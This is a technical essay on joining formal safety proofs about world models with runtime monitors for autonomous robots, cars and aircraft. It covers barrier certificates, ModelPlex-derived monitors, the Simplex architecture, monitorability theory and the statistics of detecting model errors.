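# Joining safety proofs about a world model with runtime monitors of that model

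## Why a safety proof needs a check at run time

A safety proof for an autonomous system is a mathematical argument that the system will avoid some harm, such as a collision. Nobody can write the surroundings of a robot or an aircraft directly into a theorem, so the proof uses a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. The proof's result applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. A runtime monitor is a program that tests this accuracy during operation by checking observations against the proof's assumptions, and it raises an alarm when they contradict one. The system then switches to its fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have justified separately. Researchers in control engineering, formal verification and AI safety have studied ways to combine proofs with monitors, hoping to obtain a guarantee about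 the real system.

### A proof about a windy corridor

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a robot that steps left or right along a row of cells in a wind. The intended move succeeds with probability 0.75; otherwise the robot slips one cell the opposite way. The example becomes a safety problem if we add an open stairwell at the right-hand end and a door at the left, and start the robot five cells from each.

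The world model here is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next cell. The policy, the rule by which the robot picks its actions, is to step left until it reaches the door. The safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes, is that the robot must not enter the stairwell.

The usual way to prove a safety property is with a certificate, a mathematical object that anyone can check. One common kind is the barrier function. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form that assigns each state x a number B(x) that is never negative, that is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and whose expected value after one step never exceeds its present value. If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is at most B(x₀).

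For the corridor, let d be the distance to the stairwell and let B(d) = (1/3)^d, so that B = 1 at the stairwell, where d = 0. After one step to the left, the expected value of B is 0.75 × (1/3)^(d+1) + 0.25 × (1/3)^(d−1) = (1/3)^d, so B does not grow on average. Its average at the end of a crossing therefore cannot exceed its starting value, (1/3)^5 = 1/243. Since B is 1 whenever a crossing ends in the stairwell, the probability of ending there is at most 1/243, or about 0.4 per cent. A verifier is the program that carries out this kind of check, which is often much easier than finding a suitable B.

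*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) traces barrier certificates to Prajna and Jadbabaie, who introduced them in 2004 for systems without randomness. In 2012, Steinhardt and Tedrake, drawing on Kushner's 1967 work, adapted them to random systems that run for a fixed time. Their version lets B rise on average by a small amount c per step, so the bound over T steps becomes B(x₀) + cT.

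Every version of the result has the form "if the world model is accurate, the probability of harm within T steps is at most η." The number η, called the proof risk, bounds the chance of harm that remains even when the model is exactly right. It does not measure doubt about the proof. In the corridor, η is 1/243 for every T.

### A valid proof and an unsafe robot

In the version that Kurečka and colleagues consider, the real wind differs from the model by adding 0.2 to the chance of ending up one cell to the right, so rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward moves with probability 0.55. The policy is the same and the proof is still correct, but the robot now slips towards the stairwell on 45 per cent of its moves. About 27 per cent of crossings end in a fall, some 65 times the proved bound. The bound fails because the proof requires that the expected value of B not grow,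 and under the real wind it grows by 53 per cent at each step.

The same thing has happened to a real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car round a right-angled turn in a hallway using only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They modelled the car's motion and the distance each beam should return. For several of the networks, the verification tool Verisig then proved that in this model the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The proofs involved no probabilities, so η was zero.

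The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but it also had reflective surfaces. When a beam reflects off one of these, the sensor reads as if nothing stood in that direction, and the sensor model did not include this case. One verified controller avoided the walls in nine of ten runs when most of the reflective surfaces were covered, but hit a wall in all ten when they were uncovered. A second verified controller went from nine safe runs to two. But five verified controllers trained with a different algorithm each had nine safe runs out of ten in the uncovered hallway, and a controller whose verification never finished had eight.

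About 90 per cent of the covered-hallway runs were safe, which Ivanov and colleagues take as a sign that verification correlates with safe behaviour where the sensor model holds. That reading is generous, because the controllers without a proof did about as well there. The uncovered runs are clearer evidence, though each controller had only ten runs. A later paper, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), models the reflections so that a verifier can account for them, but this corrects the model only for a known fault.

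Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, hold that any model of physics necessarily deviates from reality. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, assume that all models are wrong and ask only whether a given one predicts well. A safety proof also depends on more than the laws of motion. In the car example, the sensor model failed even though the motion model was good enough. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists assumptions about dynamics, state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions.

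### The definition in guaranteed safe AI

The same parts appear in a proposal for AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that safety-critical AI should come with a quantitative guarantee, and they define what such a guarantee consists of:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
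- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V takes the same pair and computes or estimates ψ(π, m), possibly as a range of values.

A guaranteed safe AI system is the tuple (π, m, ψ, V), provided that the verifier's result lies in some permissible set. For the corridor, ψ can be the probability of a fall, the verifier can return the range from 0 to 1/243, and the permissible set might be everything below 1 per cent.

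The second item differs from the corridor model only in that the world model may return a set of distributions instead of one. Statisticians call this a credal set, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set. Kurečka and colleagues do the same when they let the success probability lie anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85. For the stairwell, the worst case in that range raises the proved bound from 0.4 to 4.5 per cent. But the success probability in the real wind is 0.55, which is outside the range.

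ψ(π, m) depends only on the policy π and the model m, so the verifier's result would be the same whatever the wind in the actual corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues address the connection to reality with a separate requirement that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, if feasible with a margin for error. A verifier cannot check this because it cannot compare the model with reality. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the model, or the relevant parts of it, be "auditable or monitorable at run time".

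### What a monitor can get wrong

Suppose a monitor for the corridor raises an alarm whenever the robot slips twice in a row. If the model is accurate, there is still a 39 per cent chance of a false alarm within ten moves. If the real wind is blowing, there is a 21 per cent chance that the monitor misses the change over ten moves. Waiting for three slips in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent but raises the chance of a miss to 59 per cent. With so few observations, no rule makes both errors unlikely.

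Either rule will also raise a false alarm if the robot keeps walking, because chance eventually produces any run of slips. Monitoring researchers therefore use a stricter standard. Kurečka and colleagues require that, when the model is accurate, the probability of the monitor ever raising an alarm stay below a chosen number α, however long the run lasts. α is called the false-alarm probability, and a test that meets this requirement is called anytime-valid. The miss probability γ is the chance that a real departure from the model raises no alarm within a stated number of steps N.

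When a monitor raises its alarm matters as much as whether the alarm is correct. Let ν be the change time, the first step at which the world departs from the model, and τ the alarm time. The steps between them are the detection delay, during which the system keeps acting under a proof that no longer applies. In the corridor, five slips in a row carry the robot from its starting cell into the stairwell. Under the model, the probability of starting with five slips is about one in a thousand, so seeing them is strong evidence against the model. But a monitor that waits for all five raises its alarm only as the robot falls.

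A late alarm may do no damage in ordinary software, because one can suspend the program when it breaks a rule. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this does not work for a physical system, since nobody can turn back time and try something else. A car that must keep one foot away from other cars needs a monitor on its stopping distance, so that the warning comes while there is still time to brake. For the same reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify a response and a deadline for each condition they monitor. It adds that monitors can also fail, for instance because of stale data or wrong thresholds.

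Cao and colleagues, whose example is a drone in a warehouse with a changing floor plan, treat an alarm as evidence that the certificate has lost its support, and expressly not as a prediction of harm. The robot may be in no danger when the alarm comes, but the original reason for believing it safe is gone, so the fallback has to supply a new one. In the corridor, the robot might lock its wheels and stand still, which is safe if the brakes hold in the wind. Relying on the brakes is also an assumption, though a simpler one than a full model of the wind.

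### The Simplex architecture

Switching to a trusted controller predates this work on monitoring models. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted factories and defence systems to be able to install new control software without shutting down. Plant managers often refused improvements because a single bug could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described a remedy called Simplex, in which the new software runs the plant and a safety unit with a trusted controller stands by to take over.

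They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and hazardous states between the two. The distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap is the safety margin, and a switch has to happen within it. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

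Later work has settled on names for the parts, which Mehmood et al. (2021) call an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. In the original design, the baseline controller and decision module have to be trustworthy, but the advanced controller does not. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. When flying under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

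Sha also explains how the decision module can work when nobody can tell whether a command is correct. The module checks whether the command would leave the system within the region where the simple controller keeps it stable. Predicting the resulting state requires a model of the plant, so Simplex relies on a good model to protect against a bad controller. A monitor of the world model uses the same switch for the opposite case, in which the controller behaves as the proof assumed but the surroundings don't.

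The proof and the monitor each give a guarantee that holds only if the model is accurate. Under that condition, the probability of harm is at most η and the probability of an alarm is at most α. The bound α limits nuisance alarms, not harm. When the model is wrong, safety depends on whether an alarm comes, how late it comes, and what the fallback can still do by then. Can the proof and monitor together give a bound on harm in the real corridor that doesn't depend on the model of the wind?

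## Turning a proof's assumptions into conditions a monitor can check

No sensor can measure whether a model is accurate, so a monitor needs conditions on actual readings, such as two successive distances and the time between them. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* explains that engineers have to check these conditions late because they cannot settle assumptions about an environment until the environment is fixed. Some of what a proof establishes may also be hard to observe. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), designers of a monitor must first work out which variables they can observe, how much history to keep and how to represent uncertainty.

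### Sufficient and relevant assumptions

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) lists three kinds of assumption behind its proofs: that the system starts in a state from which it can avoid harm, that it moves according to the given equations, up to a stated disturbance, and that its sensor readings differ from the true state by no more than a stated error. In the corridor, these assumptions concern the robot's starting cell, the strength of the wind and the robot's ability to tell when it has reached the door.

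An assumption should have two properties. It should be sufficient, meaning the verifier can prove that the system is safe whenever the assumption holds. It should also be safety-relevant up to a bound e, meaning that at most a fraction e of the runs that violate the assumption are safe.

The proof requires only sufficiency, which a computer can establish. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible initial states and model parameters into small boxes, run the verifier on each, and keep the boxes that pass. Relevance determines whether an alarm is worth acting on. A proof that assumes noiseless sensors may be valid, but its monitor would raise an alarm almost all the time. Relevance is harder to establish than sufficiency because it depends on how often each kind of departure occurs in practice. For the five racing-car controllers that mostly stayed safe despite the reflections, e was probably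 around 0.9, so most alarms about reflections would have been correct but would have prevented no collision.

A proof's assumptions are often hard to monitor as a whole. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore split them into parts that together imply the original assumptions, estimate a confidence for each part, and combine the estimates.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the verified model. For example, suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop, or 40 metres from 20 m/s. At least every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses to hold the speed or to brake. It may hold the speed only if d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v, which leaves enough room to stop if the car brakes at the next choice. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true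 through every step of the model if it is true at the start. Here the invariant is that the car has room to stop, or d ≥ v²/10.

Monitoring the invariant would raise an alarm earlier than monitoring for a collision, but still too late, because by then the car has no room to stop and will crash even if its brakes work as modelled. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model could have produced the change from the previous readings to the current ones.

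They write this check in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Let α be one pass through the model, here a decision followed by up to 0.1 seconds of driving. The formula [α]S means that S holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩S means that S holds after at least one. A safety proof uses [α] because every run must be safe. The monitor condition is ⟨α⟩Υ⁺, where Υ⁺ means that each variable has the value just observed, so the condition is true if at least one run of the model could have produced the observed values.

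Searching for such a run is too slow to do while driving. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X therefore works on the formula in advance and reduces it to plain arithmetic. For the car, let a be the commanded acceleration, t the time since the last check, and v⁺ and d⁺ the new readings. The conditions are then:

- a = −5, or a = 0 and d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v (the controller made a permitted choice);
- v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − t(v + v⁺)/2 (the car moved as modelled);
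- 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1, v ≥ 0 and v⁺ ≥ 0 (the check was on time and the car did not reverse).

Such conditions are easy to get wrong by hand. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, the model of a water tank resets a clock to zero at each decision. Someone might copy this into the monitor as t = 0, which would be wrong because the clock has advanced by the time the monitor checks it.

If the invariant held before a step and the step passes the check, the invariant still holds afterwards. So if the readings are exact and every step has passed, the car has had room to stop at every check, whatever the true laws of motion are. But the proof still depends on the model for the next step. The checks also don't cover the moments between readings, unless we assume that the car cannot stray far from the model in a tenth of a second.

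The condition on the controller's choice can be a separate monitor that checks each command before it reaches the brakes. Engineers can then use an unverified controller, such as a neural network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a small example in which the controller sets the car's velocity directly. The main condition is p + Tv⁺ > 0, meaning the position p must still be positive after T seconds at the new velocity v⁺.

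### Inexact brakes and sensors

A real car would violate the equations above at almost every step, because its brakes never deliver exactly 5 m/s². In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer add a tolerance for such errors to the model before the proof. If the actual acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s², the proof has to allow for braking at only 4.5 m/s², which increases the stopping distance of a car travelling at 20 m/s from 40 metres to 44.4 metres. The monitor cannot observe the braking force directly, so it checks whether some acceleration within the tolerance explains the change in speed. After 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 m/s, any speed between 19.45 and 19.55 m/s passes.

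Sensor error affects the proof and the monitor differently. Suppose the distance readings can be wrong by up to one metre. The proof has to show that the controller is safe for every true distance within a metre of the reading. The monitor checks only that some true distance within a metre of the first reading could have led to one within a metre of the second. A car moving at a steady 20 m/s covers two metres between checks, so after a reading of 60 metres, the monitor accepts any next reading from 56 to 60 metres.

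A monitor that compares only pairs of readings can miss slow drift. If the obstacle moves towards the car at half a metre per second, it moves five centimetres between checks, well within the tolerance. For a sensor error of Δ, Mitsch and Platzer can only bound the total deviation after n steps by 2Δ(n + 1), which is 22 metres after one second in this example. To address this, they track the range of true values consistent with all the readings so far, and raise an alarm when no value is left. This would detect the obstacle's drift within eight seconds, but a car at 20 m/s travels 160 metres in that time.

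These results assume that sensor errors stay within the stated bound. The reflections in the racing-car hallway broke this assumption, so the theorems would not have applied there. Mitsch and Platzer leave faulty sensors to sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors to correct outliers.

Sensor uncertainty also makes monitors larger and less exact. For a ground robot with uncertain sensors, synthesizing the monitor took about half an hour and produced a formula with 10,980 operators. In simulations of a water tank with noisy sensors, 94 per cent of the steps that passed actually fit the model. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly.

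### What the fallback must do

Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback as any controller that makes only choices the verified controller model permits. In the example, braking is always permitted. If the alarm concerns a command, the fallback can replace the command before it takes effect, and the invariant still holds. An alarm about the car's motion comes after the car has already moved in a way the model doesn't allow. The theorem for this case shows only that the invariant would have held if the fallback had acted at the start of the step that triggered the alarm and the car had then moved as modelled.

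Suppose the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². The car holds 20 m/s until the obstacle is 41 metres away, and up to that point its readings are the same as on a dry road. Then it brakes. A tenth of a second later its speed is 19.8 m/s instead of 19.5, and the monitor raises an alarm, with a detection delay of one step. But the fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, and it needs 100 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

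Mitsch and Platzer acknowledged in 2016 that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. They therefore added a prediction monitor that relies on a bound on the deviation and checks, before a command takes effect, that the next state would satisfy the invariant under every deviation within that bound. For instance, if a downhill slope can add 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration, the car may hold 20 m/s only until 42.2 metres remain, rather than 42.

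This margin covers one step. If the slope continues, the brakes achieve only 4.5 m/s² and the car needs 44.4 metres to stop, so the proof that the fallback is safe must also account for the slope. The fallback can use an inexact model only if the bound on that model's error is correct.

### A trial on driving software

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the ModelPlex approach by hand to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Ishii proved properties of a simple model of a vehicle steering towards a waypoint, then ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators. A script divided the recordings into windows, each covering the approach to one waypoint, and checked the proof's conditions on the starting state, steering and acceleration. The simpler simulator produced about 2,700 windows and the more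 detailed one about 2,000.

No window that met all the conditions missed its target. The proof alone does not guarantee this, because it shows only that some sequence of control choices reaches the waypoint. However, Ishii excluded windows that did not cover the whole approach, which may have hidden some misses.

The results also allow a rough estimate of relevance if reaching the waypoint stands in for safety. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, 6.8 per cent of the windows in the simpler simulator started correctly but later broke a condition. About one in six of these still reached the waypoint. When Ishii loosened the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, three in four such windows did. So how well a broken condition predicts failure can depend on the tolerances. Ishii ran the checks after the drives, so the trial did not test a fallback.

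### Looking for the weakest assumption

A monitor that checks for the exact motion also raises alarms about harmless departures from the model. If the brakes slowed the car by 6 m/s² instead of 5, its motion would not match the equations, although the car would be safer than modelled. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer describe a way to avoid such alarms. Their method, designed for motion that has no simple formula, replaces the exact motion with the facts about it that the proof uses. While the car brakes, the proof requires only that d − v²/10 does not shrink, which is also true with stronger brakes.

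Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, starts without a model of the environment. Given a system and its sensors, he looks for the weakest assumption about the environment that makes the system safe, so as to exclude as few environments as possible. A monitor should be able to check the assumption using little time and memory, ideally amounts that don't grow with the length of the run. The assumption should also fail well before the safety property does, so that the system has time to react.

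Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars, any of which might pull out. Nobody has a model of how their drivers behave. Seshia uses the self-driving car's 40-metre braking distance and the width of the lanes to derive that it can avoid a collision if the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s, whatever the cars beyond the braking distance do. The car's LiDAR can measure these speeds, and the monitor checks them against the limits every few milliseconds.

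The derivation underestimates the stopping time, though. Seshia allows two seconds, which is how long the car takes to cover 40 metres at full speed, but braking steadily to a stop over that distance takes four. In four seconds, a car drifting sideways at just under 0.5 m/s moves almost two metres, and the gap between cars in neighbouring lanes is only one metre.

Seshia calls such manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to do it. For systems with finitely many states, he describes an algorithm that treats the environment as an opponent and maps every way it can force a violation. An assumption corresponds to a cut in this map that separates the starting states from the violations. The algorithm picks the lowest-weight cut that lies at least T steps before any violation. In an example where one car must keep another in view, the resulting assumption excludes three combinations of moves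 by the other cars. Seshia notes that the method is hard to scale and that its sensor model is highly simplified. The sensor model is itself an assumption, since the guarantee covers only environments consistent with it.

### Errors in the monitor

A mistake in a monitor is dangerous if the monitor can trigger an emergency procedure. Bernd Finkbeiner's group and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center work on Lola, a language in which engineers define a monitor by equations on streams of data. Existing tools can generate code that provably matches the definition, but the definition itself may be wrong. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer let engineers add assumptions about the monitor's inputs and assertions about its outputs. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do.

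One example is a monitor for an unmanned aircraft that can stop a take-off, open a parachute or abort a landing, but must never do two of these at once. The altitude limits rule out most combinations. The solver can rule out opening the parachute while aborting a landing only if we assume that the aircraft never lands outside its permitted area. The method found safety-critical errors, including wrong default values and faulty algorithms, in specifications based on interviews with aviation experts.

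The assumption about landing is a claim about the world. The extended version of *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, therefore also checks such assumptions during operation.

### Hard bounds and probabilities

The monitors derived from ModelPlex classify each step as possible or impossible under the model, which is enough to refute a hard bound. If the speed readings are exact, a single reading of 19.8 m/s shows that the brakes did not deliver 4.5 m/s². But a single step cannot refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the corridor, the model allows the robot to slip on any move, so every step is possible under the model however strong the real wind is, and a monitor built from ⟨α⟩Υ⁺ would never raise an alarm.

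Safety engineers face the same problem with the failure rates of components, which they often take from handbooks. Jaradat and Punnekkat's *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* proposes comparing these rates with those observed in operation, and revisiting the safety argument if an observed rate is too high. In their example of an automated factory vehicle, the limit for the control system is 3.41 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 33 million years. One failure in the first year would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher, though not proof. Ten years without a failure would be almost no evidence that the vehicle meets the limit, because even a rate thousands of times higher would probably produce no failures in that time.

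## Which assumptions any monitor can refute

The factory vehicle's failure rate is hard to check because failures are rare. Some other assumptions are impossible to check, no matter how long the monitor runs or how good its sensors are. Researchers in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies monitors, classify assumptions by what a finite series of observations can establish about them.

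### What finitely many observations can settle

When a system runs forever, a monitor has only ever watched it for a finite time. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls the observations so far good if the assumption is true in every run that could have produced them, and bad if it is false in every such run. All others are inconclusive. Inconclusive observations are "ugly" if nothing the monitor might see later could make them good or bad, in which case the monitor is useless from then on.

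Pnueli and Zaks introduced the usual definition of monitorability in 2006. An assumption is monitorable if every finite series of observations has some continuation that would permit a definite verdict. Bollig calls a series with no such continuation "ugly".

"The disturbance never exceeds d" is monitorable because a single reading above d refutes it. No number of readings can confirm it, since a later reading may exceed d. Assumptions whose every violation shows at some definite step are called safety properties. "The fault is eventually repaired" is a co-safety property. A repair confirms it, but ten years without one do not refute it. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute "faults recur forever", because the latest fault may be the last, and another may follow even a long quiet period.

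Small changes in wording can affect whether an assumption is monitorable. "Every fault is eventually repaired" is not monitorable, even though the same claim about a single fault is, because there may always be another fault that nobody repairs. Adding a deadline makes the assumption monitorable, because "every fault is repaired within ten steps" is a safety property. But this assumption is stronger, and may be false where the original was true.

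Whether a monitor can still reach a verdict may also change during a run. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example that amounts to "the second reading is normal, or normal readings recur forever". After the first reading, the monitor can still reach a verdict, because a normal second reading would confirm the claim. If the second reading is abnormal, the monitor can never reach one.

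According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), no definition of monitorability is generally accepted, and some frequently cited ones contain serious errors. The 2006 definition is too broad for a safety proof because it includes "the fault is eventually repaired", even though no monitor could ever observe a violation of it. A proof needs assumptions that observations can refute, which favours safety properties. Observations can refute the conditions that Mitsch and Platzer derive, because each one concerns a single step.

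Even a refutable assumption may take too long to refute if the monitor cannot observe the violation directly. In one of Bollig's examples, a hidden error always leads to a visible signal eventually, so the monitor is sure to detect it, but there is no upper limit on the delay. In another, the observations are the same with or without the error, so the monitor never detects it.

### Assuming more in order to check more

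The classification so far assumes nothing about the system's behavior. Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, ask what changes if the monitor can rule out some runs in advance. The example below adapts theirs from requests and acknowledgements to faults and repairs. Suppose we know that if a second fault occurs before the first is repaired, there will be no more repairs. Then two faults without a repair between them refute "every fault is eventually repaired", so the assumption makes this claim monitorable.

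Adding an assumption can also make a claim unmonitorable. The claim "there is never a leak, and the pressure eventually settles for good" is monitorable without prior assumptions, because a leak would refute it. If we assume there are no leaks, only the part about pressure remains, and no finite series of readings can prove or refute that.

Henzinger and Saraç also show how to construct, for any claim, prior assumptions meant to make it monitorable. For claims like "faults recur forever", their three constructions yield the claim itself, its negation, and an assumption that rules out every run. Under either of the first two, the monitor's verdict would be known in advance, and the third leaves no runs to monitor.

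The circularity is usually less obvious. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes a water heater whose temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step when it is heating and falls by 10 to 20 when it is not. A fault turns the heater off permanently. The monitor sees only the temperature and the switch, and checks whether the water eventually reaches 100 degrees whenever someone switches the heater on. If the readings are 0, 20 and 10 degrees, the model implies that the drop came from a fault, so the water will never reach 100 degrees and the claim is false. Without the model, the monitor could not tell from these readings whether the claim is true or false.

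But somebody may have just added cold water. Cimatti and colleagues therefore call such a verdict "conditionally false", and add another verdict, "out-of-model", for readings that no run of the model could produce. If the heater is working, the temperature will rise at the next step. The model does not allow this after a fault, so the verdict changes to out-of-model.

This also tests the prior assumptions, but only those that observations can refute. The models that Cimatti and colleagues use may include conditions that must hold infinitely often, and no finite series of readings can refute such a condition on its own.

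*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) has a similar dependence. The monitor estimates the risk of a safety violation using a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states that the monitor cannot see and produces an observation in each. Skurka and colleagues use sample runs to learn a range for each move's probability. They prove that the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would, provided the true probabilities lie within these ranges. They also take the list of possible states and moves from domain knowledge.

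A prior assumption is therefore most useful when evidence from outside the world model supports it, such as a physical limit on how fast water can heat up. If the assumption is just another part of the model, the monitor is checking one part of the model by relying on another.

### Telling two models apart

The conditions that make up a certificate also divide into hard bounds and probabilities, according to *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026). A single observation can refute a condition that limits the certificate's value in each state, with no risk of a false alarm. To refute a condition that limits the certificate's expected value after the next step, the monitor has to gather evidence over many steps, for which the paper uses a betting test.

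Sistla, Žefran and Feng proposed in 2011 to judge monitors of random systems by two accuracies. *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of their project, relates acceptance accuracy to false alarms and rejection accuracy to missed alarms. The two accuracies correspond to 1 − α and 1 − γ, if γ counts only faulty runs in which the monitor never raises an alarm. A system is monitorable in this sense if, for every error probability above zero, some monitor keeps the probability of each kind of error below it.

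Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, show that this is equivalent to deciding whether a monitor can tell which of two hidden Markov models produced a single sequence of observations. A monitor can do this with as little error as we like exactly when the total variation distance between the models is 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event, so a distance of 1 means that some event has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other. For the modelled and real winds in the corridor, one such event is that 45 per cent of moves are slips in the long run. No monitor can observe the long run, but its probability of error shrinks towards zero as the observations accumulate.

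Sistla, Žefran and Feng had claimed that no algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system is monitorable. Kiefer and Sistla corrected this by giving an efficient algorithm. Calculating the total variation distance is much harder when it is less than 1. Kiefer (2018) proves in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* that even approximating it is #P-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist.

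A distance below 1 limits how reliably any monitor can detect an error in the model. Suppose the model assumes that 10 per cent of robots leave the factory with a sticking wheel, but the true figure is 50 per cent. A monitor on one robot can learn nothing about this figure beyond whether that robot's wheel sticks. The distance is 0.4, so a monitor with a false-alarm probability of α raises an alarm in reality with a probability of at most α + 0.4. It therefore misses the error with a probability of at least 0.6 − α, however long the robot runs. Observing many robots would solve the problem. Kiefer and Sistla note that many independent sequences are enough to tell apart any two models that give different probabilities to some observations.

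In the example of the two winds, the robot slips on 25 per cent of its moves under the model and on 45 per cent in the real wind. The monitor tracks the probability of the observations in the real wind divided by their probability under the model. This ratio starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 after each slip and by 0.55/0.75 ≈ 0.73 after each intended move. The monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100.

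This rule has a false-alarm probability of at most 1 per cent, however long the robot walks. Every sequence that triggers the alarm is at least 100 times as probable in the real wind as under the model. These sequences' probabilities add up to at most 1 in the real wind, so they add up to at most 1/100 under the model.

In the real wind, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by 0.45 × ln 1.8 + 0.55 × ln 0.73 ≈ 0.094 per move. It takes about 50 moves to reach the alarm threshold of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, but an average crossing lasts only 23. If the robot slips five times at the start, it falls before any alarm, because the ratio has reached only 1.8⁵ ≈ 19. A monitor that keeps its ratio from one crossing to the next needs about two crossings, during which the chance of at least one fall is 46 per cent. These figures are for a monitor designed to detect this particular wind, which is an advantage.

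Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the real wind were half as strong, so that the robot slipped on 35 per cent of its moves, the monitor would need about 190 moves instead of 50. The chance of a fall would still be 4 per cent per crossing, ten times the proved bound. Kiefer and Sistla find the same pattern for two biased coins that land heads with probability ½ + δ and ½ − δ. The number of tosses needed to tell them apart with an error probability of ε is proportional to (1/δ²) × log(1/ε). Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of tosses, while reducing the permitted error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only about doubles it.

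Kiefer and Sistla also give a formula for a number of observations that is enough to tell apart any two distinguishable models, but it is very conservative. For two coins that land heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and an error of 1 per cent, it gives about 9,500 tosses, whereas counting heads would need about 130.

### Rare failures

Suppose a proof assumes that a component fails with a probability of at most one in a million per step, independently of earlier steps. How soon could observations contradict this? It depends on the true rate. Let the monitor count failures over a fixed number of steps N and raise an alarm if there are too many, with a false-alarm probability of at most 1 per cent and a miss probability of at most 10 per cent. The smallest such tests are roughly as follows:

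| True failure rate per step | Steps needed (N) | Failures that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 670,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 19 million | 30 |

In the third row, for example, the average number of failures in 670,000 steps would be 0.67 if the assumption were true, and the chance of four or more would be about 0.5 per cent. At the true rate, the average is 6.7 and the chance of fewer than four is 10 per cent. At ten steps per second, this test takes 19 hours and the one in the last row takes three weeks.

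No fixed number of steps is enough to detect every violation. If the true rate were 1.01 in a million, the test would take about 130 billion steps, or more than 400 years at ten steps per second. A miss probability for such an assumption therefore means little unless it is stated together with the smallest violation the monitor is supposed to detect.

A run without failures can also support the assumption. If the true rate were above one in a million, the chance of three million steps without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. But this evidence covers only the conditions during those steps, and the rate may be different under other conditions.

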